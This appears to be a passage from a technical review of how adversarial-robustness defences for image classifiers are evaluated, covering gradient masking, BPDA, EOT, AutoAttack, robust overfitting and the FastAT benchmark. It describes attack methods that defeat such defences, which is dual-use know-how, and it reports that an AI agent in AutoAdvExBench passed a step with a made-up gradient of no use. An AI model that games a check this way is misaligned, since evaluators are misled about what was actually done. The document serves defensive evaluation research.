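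A high FOSC means that the attack stopped while the gradient still indicated that a large gain was possible, as happens on a rough loss surface. Li and colleagues found this pattern in the masked TRADES models. But FOSC can also be low when the attack has failed. If the gradient is zero, FOSC is zero, so a stuck attack appears to have converged. FOSC is also zero at the wrong answer in the imbalanced-gradients example, where the gradient at +2 still points right but the attack can't go any further. FOSC also depends on the scale of the loss, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

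Talluri's framework uses FOSC in its screening step, before running computationally intensive attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the screen flagged did have gradient masking. This figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screen missed, which matters more to an evaluator deciding whether to skip further tests.

Ma and colleagues propose the gradient imbalance ratio to detect imbalance directly. It considers only the input values where the two parts of the margin gradient oppose each other. It compares the total gradient where one part is larger in magnitude with the total where the other is larger. A ratio of 1 means balance. A high ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't predict the size of the error. MART had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training, yet it was over 11 points more robust under Margin Decomposition.

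A more practical test is to run PGD on the strongest wrong class's logit alone. This attack ignores half of the margin loss, so it should normally be weaker than an attack on the full margin. It was weaker on Mądry's method but stronger on all four models with strong imbalance.

### Were the attacks simply too weak?

AutoAttack exposed all the outliers in the first table with its default settings, so they may show only a failure to use a good attack, and one attack may still cover the whole family. Ma and colleagues' results partly support this. They replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with versions of Margin Decomposition and tested both ensembles on 17 adversarially trained models. The results never differed by more than 0.40 points, even on the models with imbalanced gradients. This is not a fully independent check because the ensembles share two attacks, but the new attacks target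 the weakness that had misled PGD.

The argument is right about AutoAttack, but AutoAdvExBench claimed that an attack on any one variant would very probably work on the others. Whether that holds depends on the attack. On Mądry's network, DLR and cross-entropy differ by only half a point in the 2020 results, so an evaluator has little reason to prefer DLR. On feature scattering, the same choice changes the result by 27 points. An attack program developed on Mądry's network could therefore look fully adequate there and fail badly on another variant.

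Even a fairly strong attack can fail this way. Ma and colleagues tested MultiTargeted, which aims PGD at each wrong class in turn using the ordinary margin loss. On their model trained with Mądry's method, it left 44.67% accuracy, almost the same as the 44.52% left by targeted Auto-PGD with DLR. On the model trained with adversarial interpolation, MultiTargeted left 66.30% and Auto-PGD left 37.53%. The attacks use different step sizes as well as different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but testing only the model trained with Mądry's method would not have revealed the 29-point difference.

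AutoAttack's success on the 2020 outliers is also weaker evidence about future variants than it first seems. Croce and Hein used the network by Atzmon and colleagues to demonstrate the flaw in cross-entropy that DLR corrects, so AutoAttack was bound to do well on that network. The small reductions that later attacks have achieved on newer models are better evidence.

The masked TRADES model is the hardest case for the argument. AutoAttack showed that PGD's 28.72% was far too high, but the most effective attack in AutoAttack was Square, an inefficient search. Square was also the most effective on k-Winners-Take-All, where restarting it many times lowered the result by another 11 points. The TRADES model's true robust accuracy could likewise be well below 10.42%. AutoAttack is enough to reject the PGD result for this model, but an evaluator who needs an accurate figure would have to attack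 it further, even though three models from the same training recipe showed no masking.

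## When does a defence need an attack of its own?

The masked TRADES model needed further attacks even though it was an ordinary network. An evaluator should expect to need them from the start for a defence with an added component. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks designed to get around these broke six defences completely and one partly. The other two were Mądry's method and cascade adversarial training, a variant that adds examples made against an earlier network to the training data. Ordinary gradient-based attacks gave no reason to revise the published figures for either.

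### Four kinds of added component

| Added component | Effect on a gradient-based attack | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding | The gradient is zero, missing or wrong | Approximate the step when computing the gradient (BPDA) |
| Randomness | Each gradient reflects a single random draw | Average the gradient over many draws (EOT) |
| An optimisation loop | The gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back through the loop | Search among pictures that the loop leaves unchanged, or use BPDA |
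| A detector | The defence rejects pictures that fool the classifier | Use a loss that covers both classifier and detector |

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network sees it. A value of 121 becomes 128, and so does 122, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, runs the real defence forward but replaces the rounding step with a differentiable stand-in when it computes the gradient. For a preprocessor g that returns roughly the picture it receives, the simplest stand-in is the identity function:

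$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In the example, the attack computes the gradient at 128 and applies it to the original value. If the gradient is negative, a step of size 2 lowers 121 to 119, which rounds to 112. The network's input changes by 16, although the attacker has used only 2 of the budget.

The stand-in belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another. Even when used correctly, BPDA gives slightly wrong gradients, so it often needs more iterations.

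Sometimes the evaluator can remove whatever is obstructing the attack. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked combines several networks using error-correcting codes. Its implementation applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. When they deleted those operations during the attack and used a margin loss, robust accuracy fell from a reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each class in turn and restarting the attack brought it below 5%.

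BPDA can also fail because its stand-in is a poor match for the defence, so a defence that withstands it is not necessarily robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and decompress a picture to remove the perturbation. One of them, Hyperprior, performs well against attacks that use its own gradients, but its robust accuracy collapses under BPDA. Two others, designed to reconstruct more realistic pictures, lose only a little accuracy under the same attacks. But at the larger budget of 16/255, BPDA with a U-Net (a network that turns one image into another) sometimes beats the attack using the true gradients, which suggests some gradient masking at large budgets.

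Randomness calls for expectation over transformation, or EOT. If r₁, …, rₙ are independent draws of the defence's random choices, the attack follows the average of their gradients:

$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{\nabla_x f(x;\, r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x;\, r_n)}{n}$$

Suppose the gradient for one colour value has the right sign in 70% of draws and always has the same magnitude. An attack that uses one draw per step moves this value the wrong way 30% of the time. Averaging 40 draws per step reduces this to less than 1%. Restarting the single-draw attack is a poor substitute for averaging because every restart uses equally unreliable gradients.

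One of the 2018 defences randomly resizes and pads each picture. Its designers dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran one with EOT and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though they required the network to be wrong in all ten runs. The success criterion matters for randomised models. Tramèr and colleagues found one that misclassified unaltered MNIST digits 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same picture repeatedly.

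Some defences run an optimisation loop to replace each picture with a cleaner one before classifying it. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by writing the picture as h(z), where h produces only pictures that the loop leaves unchanged, and searching over z. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each picture with a nearby one from an image generator, so the attacker can search among the generator's outputs. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples this way, but the real loop is imprecise and altered those pictures too, so they switched to BPDA. It succeeded on only 45% of pictures, making Defense-GAN the one defence they broke only partly.

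When a defence includes a detector, an attack succeeds only if the picture fools the classifier and the detector accepts it. The evaluator also has to set how many clean pictures the detector may wrongly reject. One detector in Tramèr and colleagues' study adds noise to a picture and rejects it if the logits shift in an unusual way. It catches PGD, which makes the classifier unusually confident, and it also catches attacks that look for the smallest change, because they leave the picture so close to the decision boundary that noise changes the classifier's answer.

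Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an unaltered picture from another class and searched for a permitted change that gave the attacked picture the same logits. With one source of noise, the detector caught 17% of these pictures, compared with the 71.4% reported in its paper. Adding EOT reduced the detection rate to zero. Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work poorly on an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are hard to move that far within the budget. An attack that defeats a detector on an ordinary network may therefore need redesigning when the defence also includes adversarial training.

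### Thirteen defences without a common attack

The thirteen defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study, selected to represent different ideas, came from papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Nearly all of those papers had tried an adaptive attack of their own, compared with about a third of those examined in 2018. The attacks were too weak, often because the authors had copied one that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to theirs. Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks were consistently simpler. They grouped their methods into six themes, and most defences fell to a combination:

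| What the successful attack involved | Defences, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attacking the full defence, including any preprocessing | 7 |
| Concentrating on the few parts that mattered | 6 |
| Changing the objective, for example to one target class at a time | 6 |
| Choosing a loss that rises only as the attack gets closer to success | 5 |
| Changing the search method or its settings | 5 |
| Dealing with a weak attack used in adversarial training | 3 |

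No theme applies to more than seven of the defences, which supports their conclusion that no single strategy would have been enough to break them all. The work needed to break each defence also varied widely. For a defence that trains several networks to disagree with one another, ordinary PGD was nearly sufficient. Tripling the step size reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 iterations reduced it to 10%. A few restarts and a second standard attack then succeeded on the remaining images.

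Asymmetrical adversarial training is closer to an ordinary variant and was harder to judge. It trains one detector per class. In one version, the classifier chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the picture if that score is too low. Each detector is a standard adversarially trained network with no sign of gradient masking, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to hold.

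The original paper's attack used a weak loss, the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 3 and the best wrong class scores 1. A change that raises both scores by 2 increases this loss from 1 to 3, but the true class still wins. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class t in turn and maximised h_t − max_{i≠t} h_i, its score minus the highest of the others. In the example this loss stays at −2, so the attack gains nothing from raising both scores. Once the target class was ahead, they raised its score further to avoid rejection. The new attack lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, with the detector wrongly rejecting 5% of clean pictures. A defence can therefore need its own attack even when all its gradients are reliable.

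### k-Winners-Take-All under two attacks

Two teams attacked adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All networks, one with AutoAttack and the other with an attack built for the purpose. Croce and Hein tested a DenseNet-121, which classified 79.28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly:

| Attack on the DenseNet-121 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Published evaluation | 52.4% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
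| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square | 20.44% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 18.50% |

FAB failed on every image because this network's logits jump too often for FAB's linear estimates to be useful. Auto-PGD does better but still overestimates robust accuracy. The jumps affect Square less because it doesn't use gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 whose published robust accuracy was 50.0%. They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and PGD found adversarial examples apparently by chance. They then plotted the network's output along a random direction. The output stayed almost flat over tiny distances and jumped between levels, even though the plot covered input changes of at most 0.1% of the input range.

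A made-up example shows why this defeats PGD. Suppose the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8 as an input value rises by one unit, jumps to 1.5, falls to 1.3 over the next unit and jumps to 2.0. The gradient always indicates that raising the value lowers the loss, but raising it by two units doubles the loss. To detect this, an attack has to compare points far enough apart to have the jumps between them.

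Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average slope around the current point from 20,000 random perturbations, with a standard deviation equal to the perturbation limit of 8/255. After 100 steps, robust accuracy was 0.16%. The attack evaluates the network about 2 million times per image, roughly 300 times as many as AutoAttack needs for an image it fails to break.

This result is 18 points below AutoAttack's, but the two networks have different architectures, so the difference doesn't directly measure what AutoAttack missed. Much of it comes from AutoAttack's limited search. When Croce and Hein doubled Square's query limit to 10,000 and gave it ten restarts, accuracy was 8.0% on 500 pictures. The later run with 30 restarts, reported by RobustBench, reached 7.40%. A longer search with a standard attack therefore removes about 11 of the 18 points. The remaining 7 could reflect the different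 architecture or the inefficiency of random search.

AutoAttack refuted the published claim but still left nearly a fifth of the pictures apparently safe. The original paper's evidence was even weaker, because it treated examples transferred from an independently trained copy as the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually can't disprove a robustness claim of around 50%.

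### When a component weakens adversarial training

On ResNet-18, adversarial training alone gives more than 40% robust accuracy, so the k-Winners-Take-All activation removed nearly all the robustness that training would otherwise have provided. This can happen when a component stops the attack used in training from finding strong adversarial examples. The network then learns to resist only weak ones, and a better attack later breaks it.

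Athalye and colleagues had seen the same effect with thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers wrote an attack for the encoded values and used it in training and testing, but BPDA was much stronger. The original results had contained a warning sign, because examples made for an ordinary adversarially trained network left 67% accuracy, while the supposedly stronger direct attack left 80%.

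| Component combined with adversarial training | Published or reproduced robust accuracy | Under a stronger attack | Adversarial training without the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | about 50% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

The first three combinations are less robust than adversarial training alone. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with randomly chosen others and averages the outputs, leaves robustness roughly unchanged. The stronger attack on it included the blending step, and Tramèr and colleagues expected that more attack steps or restarts would lower the measured robustness further.

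ME-Net randomly deletes many of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image by matrix estimation before classifying it. The original evaluation used BPDA for the reconstruction and restarted the attack several times, but it computed the gradient at each step from only one random set of deleted pixels. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 sets. Robust accuracy fell from 35% to 15% without adversarial training and from 50% to 32% with it.

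They then found that the identity function was a poor stand-in for ME-Net's preprocessing, because the reconstruction returned the damaged picture almost unchanged. But using BPDA for the reconstruction alone slightly weakened the attack. They also attacked the classifier without its preprocessor and couldn't bring its accuracy below 10%, although it hadn't been trained on adversarial examples. Training on damaged pictures had apparently given it a little real robustness. A component can therefore provide some robustness on its own and still make adversarial training less effective.

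Croce and Hein tested ME-Net with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The adversarially trained model's robust accuracy fell to 26.3%, compared with a published 52.8%. Tramèr and colleagues' hand-built attack had left 32%, so AutoAttack was the stronger attack here. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone left 30.1%, and choosing the better of two attacks for each picture lowered this to 26.3%. The result comes from only 1,000 pictures, and the two teams may have tested different versions of ME-Net.

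Results in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) suggest that components added at test time still cause masking. The base network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, scores 52.50% under AutoAttack and 59.23% under Square, so AutoAttack is the stronger attack, as is normal. Adding either of two existing defences, CAAA or SODEF (which uses a neural ODE block), made a black-box attack stronger than AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore overstates the robustness of both combinations, though this alone doesn't prove that either is less robust than the base network. The paper's own two defences pass the same check and consistently improve on the base network, but this evidence comes from the defences' designers, and such evidence often failed in earlier studies.

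Nobody has measured how often a component weakens adversarial training across published defences. Attackers tend to choose defences that look breakable, so the cases here probably overstate how often this happens. They are still a good reason for an evaluator to test the same network without the component. If the network is at least as robust without it, the component has not improved robustness.

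### Can anyone automate adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For any given attack, they point out, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This doesn't contradict Croce and Hein, who offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test. The practical disagreement is over how much a fixed attack leaves undone, and four of the thirteen defences allow a comparison:

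| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Hand-built attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training loss (Max-Mahalanobis) | 31.4% | 0.00% | under 0.5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 30.4% | 0.00% | 0% at half the budget |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 52.4% | 18.50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 52.8% | 26.3% | 32% |

The hand-built attack was clearly better only on k-Winners-Take-All. On the defence with a new training loss, Tramèr and colleagues found logits near 0 and −200. Cross-entropy works badly for such logits, so they replaced it with a loss suited to the defence. AutoAttack needed no change because its DLR loss already handles them. A defence can therefore stop needing its own attack when a standard tool includes the solution.

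But these four are not a fair sample of the thirteen. AutoAttack does not work directly on many of the others, including those that detect and reject adversarial examples. Even on ME-Net, someone has to supply an approximate gradient for the reconstruction before Auto-PGD can run its automated search.

Hand-built attacks require new code, which can contain bugs. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked a classifier that combines predictions from intermediate layers, using noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Its randomness and way of combining predictions masked the gradients, but standard adaptive techniques lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. An earlier version of their report gave incorrect results because a bug had allowed perturbations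 ten times larger than the budget. Measuring the largest change in the final adversarial images would catch this kind of error.

Some researchers have tried to automate the design of the attack as well as its execution. CAA, from 2021, searches for a sequence of attacks that succeeds often and takes few steps, but the evaluator has to choose the sequence's length and how to weigh the two goals. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) introduces AutoAE, which removes those choices and builds its ensembles from AutoAttack's components. Both methods combine existing attacks, which can improve the search on an ordinary network but doesn't produce a differentiable approximation of an unfamiliar preprocessor.

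A language-model agent can attempt that, because it can read the defence's code and write a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues' informal argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns attacks chosen before the defence. Tramèr and Carlini, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later helped to build AutoAdvExBench to test such agents. It contains 51 implementations of real defences and 24 exercises from a Google course, which are published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean pictures.

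| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The Opus 4 and combined results come from the version that Carlini and colleagues published at ICML in July 2025, and the 3.7 Sonnet results come from their March preprint. The share of real defences broken rose from 21% to 37% between the two versions, and all these models are now more than a year old, so the later figure is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

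The success criterion also makes 100% an unreasonable target. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network classifies 87.14% of clean pictures correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack, which is just over half its clean accuracy. An agent that ran AutoAttack perfectly on this network would fail the test. The criterion suits defences that collapse completely, but it doesn't measure how accurately an agent has evaluated a robust model.

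The preprint also shows where agents get stuck. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps, and the table gives the number of real defences on which 3.7 Sonnet completed each one:

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture and return class probabilities | 31 |
| Make that calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a successful single-step attack | 13 |
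| Extend it to a multi-step attack | 11 |

The agent failed on twenty defences before it had computed any gradient. Outdated software caused much of the difficulty, since none of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. When the second step failed, it was usually because a component had no simple differentiable replacement. In one case the agent supplied a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which technically passed the second step but gave no useful direction for an attack.

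An adversarially trained network without added components is already differentiable, so it needs no work at the second step. The agent would only have to run the old code and choose a good attack, and AutoAttack already provides one.

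## Are the measured differences between variants real?

AutoAttack can measure two networks accurately, and using it on both removes one cause of an unfair comparison, but the scores don't show why one network did better. Besides the training method, the networks often differ in weight decay, length of training, size and training data. Chance also affects the scores, through the random seed and the choice of test images.

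### When training stops

Training for longer rarely makes an ordinary network worse on new pictures, but it can make an adversarially trained network less robust on them. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment, which lowers the learning rate after 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and again after 150. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD reached 56.8% soon after the first reduction but fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on adversarial versions of the training pictures was still going down. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, continued training cut robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

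Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It differs from catastrophic overfitting because it also happens to networks trained with multi-step attacks, and PGD still measures it.

TRADES also loses robust accuracy when it is trained too long. Its released code lowers the learning rate after 75 epochs and stops one epoch later, close to the peak. When Rice and colleagues continued the training, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best point to 49.4%. The usual comparison was therefore between TRADES near its peak and PGD training well past its peak. In their own comparison, PGD training at its best point scored 57.7%, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES, on the same architecture and under the same 20-step attack. They concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent gains over plain PGD training.

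Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy should inflate its reported accuracy, because the test images influence which model is selected. The effect was small on a ResNet-18, where the checkpoint chosen on the test set had 53.3% robust accuracy and one chosen on 1,000 held-out training images had 53.1%.

### Ordinary settings

The codebases for early-stopped PGD training and TRADES differ in weight decay, starting noise and batch-normalisation mode as well as in the loss. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that switching between these two ordinary sets of settings can change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points. If early-stopped PGD training does as well as TRADES, the difference in settings could therefore be hiding a benefit from the more elaborate TRADES loss.

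Weight decay accounts for most of this. On WideResNet-34-10, raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and changing nothing else increased accuracy under ten-step PGD from 52.08% to 56.60%, and under AutoAttack from 48.72% to 52.19%. Switching the batch normalisation mode changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points across six architectures. Accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.3 points at all three common values of weight decay, so tuning it on clean images would have given no reason to prefer the more robust value.

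The same experiments include TRADES, which makes it possible to separate the method from the setting. These are AutoAttack results for WideResNet-34-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Training method | Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

When PGD training and TRADES use the same weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on which of the two values they share. If only PGD training uses the higher value, it leads by 1.3 points, and if only TRADES does, TRADES leads by 5.1. These figures come from four networks tested with the same attack. Rice and colleagues compared PGD training at the higher weight decay with TRADES at the lower one, which probably hid a real but modest advantage for TRADES.

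*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that more weight decay improves TRADES by about 4 points, but the gains in its own results range from 2.0 to 3.8, depending on the network, the exact perturbation budget and the batch normalisation mode. It lists one figure for each setting and doesn't report variation between seeds, so the smallest differences may be noise. More weight decay helped in every pair of runs, including those for two fast methods, FGSM-RS and FreeAT, which gained 1.1 and 1.4 points.

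Such mismatches were common. The study collected the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 published methods. Four used a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴, nine used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. An evaluator who downloads these models and runs AutoAttack on each can rank the models soundly, but can't treat the result as a ranking of the methods.

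Settings also interact. Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, trained many variants on one ResNet-18 for 150 epochs, without early stopping by default. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test pictures:

| Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 37.2% |
| The same, with label smoothing | 38.8% |
| MART | 39% |
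| The same as plain, with batches of 8 pictures | 41.8% |
| The same as plain, with the Adam optimiser | 42.5% |
| TRADES | 43.3% |
| AT-AWP, which also perturbs the weights during training | 45.7% |

Switching the optimiser to Adam improved plain PGD training by 5.3 points, about three times as much as MART's new loss did. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, which kept the checkpoint with the best PGD result, Adam lowered a ResNet-18 from 48.51% to 44.04%. The two studies differ in other settings too, but early stopping is a plausible reason for the reversal, because slowing overfitting helps a run that goes on too long but may not help one that stops in time.

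Stutz and colleagues measured how much a network's adversarial loss rises when they randomly perturb its weights. Across the networks they trained, this increase had a correlation of 0.85 with adversarial loss on test images. TRADES, MART and AT-AWP lowered both the increase and the test loss, but so did generic measures such as weight decay and noisy labels. Part of a specialised loss's benefit may therefore come from ordinary protection against overfitting, which an evaluator can easily add to the baseline.

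### The FastAT Benchmark

The obvious remedy is to retrain every method under the same conditions, as Pan and Yao did for fast adversarial training in April 2026. They reimplemented 21 methods, including PGD training as a reference, in one codebase and used each to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also report results for 20 of the methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using a PreActResNet-18. They trained each network for 100 epochs with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and no outside data, selected the checkpoint using a validation set of 1,000 or 2,000 training images, and ran each experiment with three seeds.

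The table shows the mean AutoAttack accuracy and the standard deviation across the three runs for twelve of the methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 2,605 s |
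| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 | 2,647 s |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.44 ± 0.14 | 25.84 ± 0.24 | 18.90 ± 0.28 | 2,552 s |
| GAT | 49.15 ± 0.15 | 22.06 ± 0.08 | 11.33 ± 0.06 | 2,876 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 18.74 ± 0.11 | 1,824 s |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 6,954 s |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 1,902 s |
| SSAT | 38.33 ± 1.55 | 18.83 ± 0.73 | 11.94 ± 0.12 | 2,121 s |
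| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 | 1,996 s |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 | 2,943 s |

NuAT penalises predictions that change when a picture is altered slightly, and LIET removes label information from training. FGSM-UAP starts its single step from a universal perturbation, one pattern meant to fool the network on many pictures. Including two relatives of FGSM-UAP that the table omits, six single-step methods score between 49.4% and 50.1% on CIFAR-10. They come within about a percentage point of the best PGD result in well under half the training time.

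The table has two rows for PGD training, with 44.33% and 50.49% on CIFAR-10, and their labels differ only in weight averaging. But Pan and Yao also write that they applied weight averaging, and label smoothing of 0.4, to every method. If they did, the table should not have a row for PGD training without weight averaging.

Judging by the reported memory use, plain PGD training was probably the only method without weight averaging, which needs memory for a second set of weights. Plain PGD training used 1.30 GB on CIFAR-10, while every other method used at least 1.39 GB. On the other two datasets, it also used 0.08 or 0.09 GB less than the next-lowest method. It is unclear whether plain PGD training included label smoothing.

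On this reading, the fair reference for the fast methods is 50.49%. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the other methods, including PGD with weight averaging, surpass plain PGD by more than 0.01 points, the gap between plain PGD and FreeAT. No method surpasses PGD with weight averaging on either CIFAR dataset, and only LIET does on Tiny-ImageNet, by 0.11 points.

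The benchmark's score for plain PGD training also looks low compared with a published result. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports 48.51% for a ResNet-18 trained with plain PGD, without weight averaging or label smoothing. That is 4 points higher than in the benchmark, for nominally the same method and architecture. The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the gap. Pan and Yao changed the rate smoothly, and Rice and colleagues found that every smoother schedule they tried gave a worse best result than a sudden drop. Measured against 48.51%, the gain from weight averaging would be about 2 points instead of 6.

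Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison, since they may suit some methods better than others. NuAT came second on CIFAR-10 but last on both of the harder datasets, and GAT fell from eighth of 21 to eighteenth of 20. These methods may scale badly, or their own parameters may have needed adjusting for 100 or 200 classes. Giving every method an equal amount of tuning would be closer to how people use them but would take far more computation. Chao Pan also co-wrote the papers behind four of the 21 methods, LIET and the three based on universal perturbations. The code is public and none of the four comes first on CIFAR-10, but it would be useful for the researchers who developed the other methods to check how the benchmark runs them.

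### Would a cheaper attack give the same ranking?

Pan and Yao tested every network with three kinds of attack, so their results also show how far a ranking depends on the attack. These are the CIFAR-10 means for six methods:

| Method | 50-step PGD | CR attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.51% | 50.49% |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.11% | 50.10% |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.93% | 49.99% |
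| PGD | 46.31% | 44.50% | 44.33% |
| SSAT | 51.46% | 38.32% | 38.33% |
| ELLE | 47.19% | 39.77% | 32.46% |

The CR attack, which searches partly outside the permitted budget, is a good substitute for AutoAttack on most of these networks. The two attacks differ by no more than 0.2 points in 59 of 62 cases across the three datasets. On CIFAR-10 they rank the variants in the same order, with two exceptions. FreeAT and plain PGD training, which are 0.01 points apart under AutoAttack, swap places under CR, and ELLE, which is last under AutoAttack, ranks higher.

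ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack has a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, so the runs cannot have been similar. If two of them scored alike, the mean and standard deviation imply that those two reached about 47% and the third about 3%. The same calculation gives 47% and 25% under the CR attack, and 52% and 37% under 50-step PGD. On this reconstruction, the CR attack agreed with AutoAttack on two of ELLE's networks but gave an accuracy 22 points too high on the third. NuAT on CIFAR-100, another unstable case, scored 17.66% under the CR attack and 14.41% under AutoAttack. The CR attack, which needs less compute, can therefore rank networks whose training went well, but it can understate how badly a run has failed.

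Fifty-step PGD is less reliable even for ranking methods. SSAT scores 5 points higher than plain PGD training under 50-step PGD but 6 points lower under AutoAttack. The two attacks' rankings of the 21 methods have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but most of that agreement comes from separating good methods from bad ones, not from ordering the good ones. For example, PGD training with weight averaging ranks first under AutoAttack but only eighth under 50-step PGD.

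Fifty-step PGD overstates robustness by different amounts for different methods, which can distort a ranking. Relative to AutoAttack, it overstates plain PGD training by 2.0 points, PGD training with weight averaging by 3.7, and all the other methods by 4.4 or more. The error favours the fast methods, which the benchmark was designed to assess. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* similarly reports that stopping the training attack early, as FAT does, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by less than a point under ten-step PGD but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack.

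PGD also affected the benchmark's AutoAttack results, because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. This rule can select a checkpoint because PGD fails on it if the training method sometimes masks gradients. SSAT and ELLE might have scored higher under AutoAttack if Pan and Yao had used a stronger attack to select their checkpoints.

### How large a difference has to be

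Suppose a network's true robust accuracy, over all pictures of the relevant kind, is p, and an evaluator measures it on n randomly chosen pictures. Even with a perfect attack, the result varies from one set of pictures to another, with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 50% measured on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 1 point either way. With 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 points. If two such networks were tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between them would be 0.7 points, and a lead of less than 1.4 points would not be convincing.

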